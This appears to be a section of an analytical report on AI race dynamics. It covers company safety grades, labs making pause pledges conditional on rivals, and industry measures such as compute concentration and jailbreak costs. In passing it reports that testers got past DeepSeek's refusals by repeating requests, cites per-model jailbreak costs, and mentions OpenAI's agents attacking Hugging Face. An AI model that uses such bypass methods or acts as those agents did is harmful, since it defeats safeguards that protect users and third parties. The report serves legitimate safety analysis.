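The argument is speculative, and its later steps are weaker than its early ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, an assumption that has held up well so far. It is less clear that people who still have votes, property and armies would let their influence decline over decades without using any of them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others, which is plausible but hard to test in advance.

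### What bank supervisors missed

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank could survive its own losses. Borio (2003) argued in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* that they should pay more attention to the system as a whole.

A bank that sells risky assets in a downturn makes itself safer. But if many banks sell the same assets at once, prices collapse and all of them lose money. VoxEU's *We are all macroprudentialists now* compares a regulator who understands this to an asset manager, who cares whether the investments in a portfolio will lose value at the same time. The regulator should likewise care whether banks will fail at the same time.

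One way to measure a bank's part in the financial system's risk builds on "value at risk", the loss that a bank will exceed only rarely, say 1 percent of the time. Adrian and Brunnermeier's *CoVaR* calculates the same figure for the whole system, first with a particular bank in its usual condition and then with that bank in distress, and calls the difference ΔCoVaR.

Suppose the system's value at risk is $100 billion when a large bank is in its usual condition and $160 billion when it is in distress. The bank's ΔCoVaR is the difference, $60 billion. Distress at a small, reckless bank might raise the figure only from $100 billion to $102 billion. A supervisor who graded each bank separately would give the reckless bank the worse mark, although distress at the large bank raises the system's value at risk by 30 times as much.

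Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate that a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR, calculated at the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the values that banks reached in the crisis. That would have been a useful but far from complete warning. Liberty Street Economics (2011), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, presents ΔCoVaR as a complement to measures of single banks and describes a bank's contribution to systemic risk as "noncausal". Trouble in the system may be causing the bank's distress, rather than the reverse.

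A similar question for AI would be how much the total risk changes when a developer enters, leaves or changes its behaviour. In Armstrong's race with four teams, removing one team lowers the risk from 75 to 67 percent, so each team contributes about eight percentage points. A rater could not find that figure by examining the team alone.

The comparison with banking has several limits. Economists can estimate ΔCoVaR from years of market prices and past crises, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. A financial system can usually absorb the failure of one bank, while one AI developer's failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Banks harm one another mainly when they are in trouble, but an AI developer may put the most pressure on its rivals when it is doing well, and a measure based on distress would miss that pressure. Bank losses can be added up in dollars, but there is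 no common unit for adding the harm from a pandemic to a loss of political influence.

### The case for grading companies anyway

Defenders of company grades can reply that an industry's structure is made up of what its companies do. A race continues because companies decide to keep racing, and those companies have the models, the staff and the power to stop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also concentrates on what individual organisations can do, although it includes a section on the wider ecosystem.

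Simple mathematics supports this defence, because the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, however their failures are linked. If nine developers each got their risk below 0.01 percent, the total risk would be below 0.09 percent. A high enough standard, met by every developer, would therefore keep the risk of accidents low, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of how developers race each other.

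But "everyone" has to include developers that no rater covers, and the standard has to be absolute, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still be dangerous. No existing grade comes close to showing that a company's risk is below 0.01 percent. A company might also be unable to keep to such a standard alone, for the reasons given in the race models. Even if every company kept to it, the limit would cover only catastrophes caused by a single developer, not concentrated power or gradual disempowerment.

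Another defence is that raters already score some of the behaviour that shapes the industry. The AI Safety Index covers how companies lobby on safety laws and whether they have endorsed a conditional ban on superintelligence. A law that binds every developer could end a race that no company can leave alone, so a company's lobbying may matter more than anything it does to its own models.

The index gives these subjects little weight. If reviewers weight the ten indicators in information sharing equally, lobbying and the ban together make up about 3 percent of the overall grade. Adding the three indicators on international commitments and reporting brings this to about 8 percent. Raters could easily increase those weights, but even if all nine companies scored well on lobbying, their grades would not show whether a law had passed or a treaty had come into force.

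Support for coordination is also hard to grade. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. A rater cannot tell from these statements alone whether the companies are sincere. A sincere company might well set such conditions. In an earlier model from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that faces a high enough risk wants to stop if its rival stops and to continue if it doesn't. The companies' work on verification, or the lack of it, would be better evidence.

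The most promising defence of grades is that they can reward restraint. Suppose that good grades bring companies customers and recruits, and that going from no precautions to full precautions earns a reward worth a tenth of winning Armstrong's race. With four teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team would then choose a safety level of 0.35 instead of 0.25, and the risk of disaster would fall from 75 to 65 percent. But eliminating the risk would take a reward worth three quarters of the prize, and no grade will be worth that much to companies that expect the winner to dominate the world economy.

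Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm convincingly commits itself to caution, its rivals should slow down too. This also happens in Armstrong's race, where two teams both chose a safety level of 0.5. If one team binds itself to 0.7 and the other knows this, the other wins more often and so has more to lose from an accident. Its best choice rises to about 0.62, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to about 34 percent. The committed team wins only 43 percent of the time, but it is still better off because its wins are much less likely to end in disaster.

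When a careful company slows down, its rivals might speed up to fill the gap. Suppose the careful company has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with each model it releases, and its careless rivals have a 1 percent chance. If the careful company releases six of the ten frontier models in a year, the total risk is about 4.5 percent. If it releases only two and its rivals release the other eight, the risk rises to 7.9 percent, even though every company is as careful with each model as before. Companies have an interest in making this argument because it justifies staying at the front, but it could still be right.

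How rivals respond to a company's safety commitment depends largely on whether they believe it and can see whether the company keeps it. Raters could help with both, but much of their current evidence comes only from what companies say about themselves.

How quickly firms learn what their rivals are doing also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster, even though both would rather stop together. Shortening the delay usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can at first do harm, because each firm waits to see the other stop before stopping itself. If firms trust each other very little, they race to disaster however short the delay is. The AI Safety Index comes out about every six months, so a company that secretly broke a promise to slow down could be well ahead before its grade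 changed.

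## How competition shows in the companies' own promises

In the race models, a developer cuts its precautions because a rival might get ahead. The pause commitments that companies rewrote in 2025 and 2026 come closest to showing this pressure in practice, because the new versions from three of the four companies below refer to rivals' behaviour.

| | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
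| Anthropic | May 2025: pause training if the required security isn't ready | February 2026: delay only if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models with "medium" risk or less after safeguards | April 2025: may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put release or development on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards aren't ready | February 2025: may adopt its protocols only if other developers do the same |
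| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model if its risk is critical and Meta can't reduce it | July 2026: a weaker commitment, according to the AI Safety Index |

### Anthropic reverses its default

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, covered cases where a model needed the company's third level of safeguards, called ASL-3, before they were ready. Anthropic would first look for stopgaps that gave the same protection. If it found none, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

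A footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did so, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) made the company's promises to delay normally depend on its rivals. Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay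 until its own are at least as good.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Rivals are close and all have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them |
| Rivals are close and one is careless | Pause, but may lower the requirements | No promise to delay |
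| Anthropic can't tell what rivals are doing | Pause until safeguards are ready | Use its best judgement |

The last row may matter most, since Anthropic expects to lack information about rivals in many cases. Under the new policy, that lack of information can be a reason to continue, which it was not under the old one.

Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, but this is true of any company and adds no obligation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

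Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

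Only the last reason is about acting alone, and none of the three is simply that a rival might win. But in the policy itself, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a careful developer pauses and less careful ones set the pace, though it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because of the competitive pressure it expected, before any rival had forced it to choose.

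### Rivals in the other frameworks

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements for a kind of danger if a rival releases a system that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it has. When OpenAI announced the clause, it presented it as a response to shifts in the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

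A less conspicuous part of the framework also has OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. The conditions about announcing a change and staying ahead of the rival apply only to the formal clause.

Whether such a clause does harm depends on how freely attackers can choose between models. Suppose four companies each face 100 attempts at misuse a year. Three of them block 99 and the fourth blocks 90, so 13 attempts succeed across the industry. If the three careful companies relax their safeguards until they block only 91, the total rises to 37. But if attackers can choose any model, all 400 attempts will go to the fourth company and 40 will succeed, whether or not the other three relax.

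That reasoning works only for misuse, where an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. When the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, each company's risk adds to the others'. Yet OpenAI's clause covers every category that its framework tracks, including AI that improves itself.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival keeps OpenAI from falling below the weakest company, but one careless developer could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level. Stelling and colleagues warn about this collective weakening.

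Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or release if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, but let the company take other precautions instead, such as more precise tests. In the February 2025 version, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less if only one developer adopted them. METR still counted the next version among the frameworks with conditions for halting both release and development. But by July 2026, a reviewer for the AI Safety Index judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

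Meta's promise to stop development applied only at the "critical" threshold. Meta defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and its model would not do so uniquely if a rival's model already made the same attack possible. On a plain reading, Meta's promise depended on its rivals from the start. The index's reviewers found that Meta had since backslid on pausing, and that its framework gave the board no power over release decisions.

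These changes are consistent with race dynamics but do not prove them. As models approached the danger thresholds, promises to stop became harder to keep for every company at about the same time, and that alone could have led all four to retreat. The political climate also changed for all of them. The references to rivals are better evidence of competition, although a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons might also use its rivals as an excuse.

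### What the retreat cost in grades

One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got a B- for its framework, the highest grade in that domain, and kept first place overall with its overall score barely changed.

The index's scoring method limits how much larger the penalty could have been, because safety frameworks are one of six domains and pausing is one subject among many within that domain. If the panel had lowered Anthropic's framework grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would have fallen by 0.17, less than half of its 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. Even an F for the whole framework would have left Anthropic with about 2.2 points, in second place and ahead of Google DeepMind.

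A larger weight would not solve the problem, because much of the harm the reviewer described would happen at other companies. If OpenAI or Meta takes fewer precautions because Anthropic dropped its promise, the index lowers OpenAI's or Meta's grade. In the race model, one team's binding commitment to caution made its rival more careful too. If the team withdrew it, a rater would blame the rival for the rival's share of the damage.

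SaferAI's peer ceiling has a related weakness, because it falls if the company with the strongest promise weakens it. Companies that had never promised much would then appear closer to what is achievable, even though they had changed nothing.

Grades also describe a company's current position. A developer that withdraws a pause commitment ends up with much the same policy text as one that never made the commitment, and may get the same score. That score is a reasonable measure of today's protection, but it doesn't reflect what rivals, employees and governments lost if they relied on the old promise when making decisions.

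Raters should be careful about penalising companies for withdrawing a promise, though. Stelling and colleagues complain that some companies have weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from sensible revision unless the company publishes a record of changes. Anthropic published such a record and a long explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the company for giving up hard commitments but preferred an open withdrawal to a silent breach. A rater who punished the withdrawal more severely than an undetected breach would encourage companies to keep promises on paper that they don't intend to honour.

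### The case for a conditional pledge

Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone can make the world less safe, because it loses customers, influence and the ability to study the most advanced models while companies with weaker safeguards take its place. The race models don't show whether this is right, since a pause can either slow rivals down or leave them more of the market.

A strict promise can also bias the judgement that triggers it. If declaring a model dangerous means stopping work, executives have a strong reason to decide that the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic says it often is. The company reports that it adopted its ASL-3 safeguards anyway in uncertain cases. But it was able to implement those safeguards, so this is weak evidence of what it would have done if the only precaution available had been a long pause.

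One of the better arguments on the other side is that a weaker promise could set an example for rivals. Anthropic credits its original, stronger policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. A condition about rivals is also easy to use as an excuse, since a leading developer can almost always point to a competitor that is close behind and less careful.

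An evaluator who marks down every conditional pledge therefore takes a side in an unsettled dispute. Stelling and colleagues do so with their standard that a company should pause whenever it can't achieve the safeguards its own thresholds require. The Future of Life Institute does so too, but unevenly. It advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats, while its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta didn't mention pausing. It also listed OpenAI's call for global institutions that could slow development as a sign of progress, even though a company can support a collective slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone.

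### A condition that others can check

Raters could instead judge how well a company has specified its condition for pausing. If two companies each promise to pause as soon as the other does, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. To avoid this, companies need a trigger for pausing, a way to verify that the others have paused, and a judge whose decision they all accept.

| | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
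|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A highly capable model, combined with the position of rivals | A rival's release of a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Verification | Strong evidence about competitors | Rigorous confirmation, with a public announcement if OpenAI lowers its safeguards |
| Judge | Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership |

OpenAI's clause is easier to check in one respect, because outsiders would learn that the company had used it. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is harder to trigger, because it requires strong evidence about all of them. If Anthropic had five careful competitors and an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have evidence about all five only about 33 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the promise might not bind Anthropic, even though every rival was being careful.

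Raters and auditors could help by collecting comparable evidence about every developer. But neither company has given an outsider the final decision. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Under its policy, outsiders review some risk reports and may publish their disagreements, but they can't order a delay.

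A company can also stop without an agreement, as OpenAI partly did in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company described the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards.

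This is evidence that a leading developer will accept some delay while its rivals continue, but it also shows how much discretion the company kept. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached it, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework and was continuing some Astra training under stricter security.

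OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but OpenAI itself decided when to slow down, which safeguards were enough and when to resume.

### From separate pledges to a joint slowdown

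In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development together, within days of each other. Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all this support depended on rivals stopping too, in China as well as the United States, and that no company offered to go first. The statements also left open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

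The companies' frameworks show how hard it would be to agree on a trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. For its Critical level, OpenAI requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at about five times the 2024 pace for several months. A model that doubled the pace would reach Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed threshold, so one company might think it had to stop while the other thought it could continue.

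Even one company's definition can be unclear. Readers of Anthropic's policy could take "progress" to mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

A single shared measure would be easier to check, because an outsider could run the same test on every company's models. But if the measure captured only part of what makes a model capable, a company could stay under the agreed limit while its models became more dangerous in ways the test didn't measure.

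Developers could use several tests of models' abilities, such as finding security flaws, but these may produce the same ambiguous results that Anthropic complained about. Even with a perfect measure as the trigger, someone would still have to decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough for it to continue.

Publishing results on the same tests would still be a useful first step, because companies can't verify a shared limit until they measure the same thing.

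If the companies did agree to a joint slowdown, no existing indicator would record it properly. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for the Seoul commitments, and the institute could add a similar one for the slowdown. Information sharing would then have eleven indicators. If reviewers weighted them equally, moving from an F to an A on the new one would add about 0.06 points to a company's overall score. The indicator on existential safety strategy is a better fit because it covers plans for governance, but each reviewer would decide how much the agreement counted. SaferAI would give credit only if a company wrote the terms into its safety framework.

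All of these would credit each company for its own signature. If eight developers signed and the ninth kept racing, the eight could get the same credit as if all nine had signed. But under the conditions Anthropic and OpenAI set in mid-2026, one well-resourced holdout might keep the agreement from taking effect.

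## Measures of the industry as a whole

Several groups already measure parts of the AI industry's structure, mostly to track progress or markets rather than safety. Their figures cover how close competitors are to each other, how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and who holds the computing power. Other measures, such as how much time developers allow for safety tests, would depend largely on the companies' own records.

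### How close the competitors are

The gap between competitors affects how hard they race, and some companies' promises depend on it. Anthropic, for example, promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead, so someone has to decide what counts as a clear lead.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses scores from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's had 1,495, Google's had 1,494 and OpenAI's had 1,481. By the usual formula for such scores, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means people would prefer its model's answer about 53 percent of the time. In the previous year's edition, the top four companies were about 97 points apart, which corresponds to a preference rate of 64 percent.

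Stanford HAI also reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 percent, and the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent. These percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena score would shrink the 3.3 percent lead to 2 percent without changing any votes. Based on the scores, the best closed model would be expected to win about 57 percent of votes against the best open one, and the best American model about 56 percent against the best Chinese one.

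A gap between developers is easier to interpret when it is measured in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. A developer that spent three months testing a finished model before release could lose its lead.

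A developer's standing depends heavily on the choice of test. xAI came second on Arena in March, but its Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April, scored 149 on Epoch AI's index, about 12 points below a model that OpenAI released the same month. Epoch equates an average gap of 8 points with about four months, so 12 points would be about six months. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic and OpenAI at 53 on its own index and Meta at 48. A month later, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

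Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones also differ. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap has "effectively closed", while Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Both could be right if people like Chinese models' answers almost as much as American models' answers, even though the Chinese models do worse on difficult benchmarks. The benchmarks are probably the better guide for a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities.

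### How soon open models catch up

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimates the gap at 4.4 months by comparing how long a task each kind of model can handle.

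Open models trail the best closed ones, and this gap gives defenders time to prepare. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, measured the gap for cyberattacks in mid-2026. It found that the best open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025.

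The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. The higher one comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. The two groups use different tests, so this isn't good evidence that the gap has widened again. For one kind of attack, the time to prepare had already run out. Epoch AI reported later that month that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

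Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used one to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who worked on SaferAI's study of frameworks, thinks that is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

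### Who holds the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 percent and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, and Epoch AI thinks the smuggling may be significant but is unlikely to come close to closing the gap.

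The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, takes more than the top few companies into account. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. If three companies have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Five companies with 20 percent each give 5 × 400 = 2,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

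Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) makes this calculation possible for five frontier developers. It estimates how much computing power they used at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
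| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The result, about 2,200, is close to the lowest possible for five companies, so they share this computing power fairly evenly. The estimates are rough, especially for Google DeepMind, whose figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. At 2.5 million, the index would be about 2,450. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) so far covers only American developers, so the calculation excludes Mistral and all Chinese companies.

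The choice of market affects the result far more than these uncertainties do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers used about 38 percent of that, and the squares of their percentage shares of the world total sum to 325. Including other users would raise this sum, but not by much if most of them are small.

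Calculating the index for ownership gives a third result. Google's 25 percent share contributes 625. The other four large owners have 46 percent between them, which adds at least 529 however it is split, so the index is at least 1,150.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Ownership figures are therefore more useful for assessing who could cut off a developer's access to computing power than for assessing the danger of a race between developers, which is better measured by the computing power each one uses.

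The indices for use and ownership can also change separately. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. If nothing else had changed since the end of 2025, this would have raised the index for use from 2,219 to about 2,360 and left the index for ownership unchanged. Neither index would measure Anthropic's dependence on a direct competitor for part of its computing power.

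The share of AI computing power used by a few developers may rise quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent, and each year their computing power quadrupled while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration and notes that chip production might not keep up.

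### Why one number would mislead

A regulator might want a low Herfindahl-Hirschman index because it means power is spread more widely, but having more developers can also mean a more dangerous race.

If an industry grows from three equal companies to five, its concentration index falls from 3,333 to 2,000. In the simplest version of Armstrong's race model, with enmity and μ both set to 1, the same change raises the risk of disaster from 67 to 80 percent.

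A rater could try to combine the two dangers by dividing the concentration index by 100, so that both run from 0 to 100, and averaging them. Three companies would score (67 + 33) / 2 = 50, and five would score (80 + 20) / 2 = 50. Any number of companies, including one, would score 50, because adding companies raises the race score by exactly as much as it lowers the concentration score.

If the weights are unequal, the ranking depends on which risk gets more weight. With 60 percent of the weight on the race, five companies look more dangerous than three, by 56 to 53. With 60 percent on concentration, three look more dangerous, by 47 to 44. Real races won't follow Armstrong's formula this neatly, but anyone who publishes a single number for structural risk still has to decide how much a monopoly matters compared with an accident, and most readers would see only the number.

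The gap between closed and open models is also hard to rate as good or bad, because a longer gap gives defenders more time but leaves fewer people in control of the most powerful models.

A single index does have advantages. Politicians and journalists can remember it, and a sudden rise in it is hard to ignore. With a set of separate measures, a company or government can quote whichever one looks best. A developer might cite new competitors as a sign of falling concentration without mentioning that all developers had shortened their tests.

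A set of measures still seems better. A government that mainly fears accidents and one that mainly fears a monopoly could use the same figures and argue openly about what to do. To limit selective quoting, the publisher could release all the measures together and say in advance what would count as a warning, such as the gap in cyber abilities falling below three months.

### The least protected model

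For some measures, hardly anyone disputes which direction is safer. One is the strength of the safeguards on the least protected frontier model. Attackers who fail with one model can try another, so the least protected one largely determines what they can do.

FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four models. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The estimates were $58 for Grok 4.5, less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the last two models. For hacking alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok at $24.

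Breaking Grok costs $58. If breaking Anthropic's and OpenAI's models costs $14,000 each and breaking the fourth model costs $300, the average is about $7,100. If Anthropic and OpenAI made their models ten times as expensive to break, the average would rise to about $70,000, but an attacker could still break Grok for $58. The minimum is therefore more useful than the average here.

FAR.AI's cost estimates assume an attacker who has its tools but little skill. Experts found many more jailbreaks for some models, so the real minimum cost may be even lower. FAR.AI did not test open models, whose safeguards users can often remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the requests.

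If the measure included every open model, the minimum would be close to zero and would hardly change. A more informative version would give the lowest cost of getting a particular dangerous ability from any available model. For example, help with a certain kind of cyberattack might cost $14,000 while only well-protected closed models can provide it, and almost nothing once an open model can provide it too. A regulator could use the gap in months to estimate when the cost will drop.

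FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard, a list of attacks that every frontier model should withstand. A rater could report the share of frontier models that meet it. Like SaferAI's peer ceiling, the standard is hard to dismiss as impossible, because it is based on defences that some developers already use. However, FAR.AI stresses that a model can meet it and still be insecure.

### Tests, internal models and binding rules

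A regulator could measure the time allowed for safety tests by asking each developer when outside testers first received the final version of a model and when the company released it. The shortest interval in the industry would probably be a better indicator of competition between developers than the average. If the shortest interval fell from eight weeks to two while models became more capable, that would be a strong sign that competition was reducing safety work.

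Some of these dates are already public. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after deciding that the model might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. Some tests must have started before that decision, so the 27 days don't show how long testing took. A company could also hand over a model early but give testers so little access that the extra weeks are worthless, so the measure should include how many hours testers worked and what they could see.

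The gap between internal and public models could be measured on the same scale as the gap between public ones. Suppose the leading developer's best internal model scores six points higher on Epoch's index than its best public one, or roughly three months of progress. If open models are four months behind the public model, they are about seven months behind the internal one. Defenders with access to the internal model would have that longer period to prepare, but everyone else would not know what the developer's best model can do.

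Publishing how far each company's internal models are ahead of its public ones could make the race worse, since teams that know their rivals' capabilities can have more reason to cut corners. Companies could instead report the gap confidentially to a regulator, which could publish only the largest one. Benaich reports a related figure that Anthropic publishes: Claude led 26 percent of the company's measured research and development on models in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. This shows how much Anthropic relies on its models, but not how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones.

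The share of frontier developers under binding rules depends on which rules a rater counts. A duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a duty to pass an audit, so a rater should count each duty separately, and count voluntary schemes separately too. The White House accord, a voluntary scheme, covers the owners of five of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index.

Counting companies can also hide gaps in what a scheme covers. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones. A company that releases both kinds would count as covered even though the framework leaves out its open models.

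### Reworking the company grades

Raters could learn more about the industry from the scores they already have. The nine scores that the Future of Life Institute published for summer 2026 have a mean of 1.27, which would be a D under the institute's rounding. The lowest is Mistral's 0.33, an F.

A regulator could use the mean to judge whether weak practice is normal. With a mean of 1.27, weak practice evidently is normal, which suggests that correcting one or two companies wouldn't be enough. But the mean depends on which companies the institute includes. Dropping DeepSeek from the next edition, as the institute considered doing for this one, would raise the mean to 1.38 even if no other company's score changed.

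The minimum shows how little a developer can demonstrate and still operate, so it is more useful for deciding whether the law should set a floor. Adding a company can lower the minimum but never raise it, which makes sense because a new developer brings its own risk. Its weakness is that it ignores the other companies' scores, so it would stay at Mistral's 0.33 even if the other eight all earned an A. Mistral's score also partly reflects how little it discloses, so a regulator should first demand information.

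Neither figure accounts for how much a company could do with its models. Weighting the safety scores by capability would do little to fix this, because scales like Epoch AI's have no natural zero and the leading companies all score around 150 or 160, so their weights would be nearly equal. Two alternatives are to weight by computing power or to include only companies close to the leader in capability. The table applies both to the summer 2026 grades, using Epoch's estimates of computing power and its capability scores from about the same time.

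| Companies included | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1.27 | 0.33 |
| The five with estimates of computing power | 1.78 | 0.65 |
| The same five, weighted by computing power | 1.96 | 0.65 |
| The four within 8 points of the most capable model | 2.07 | 1.32 |
| Those four and Alibaba Cloud | 1.83 | 0.87 |

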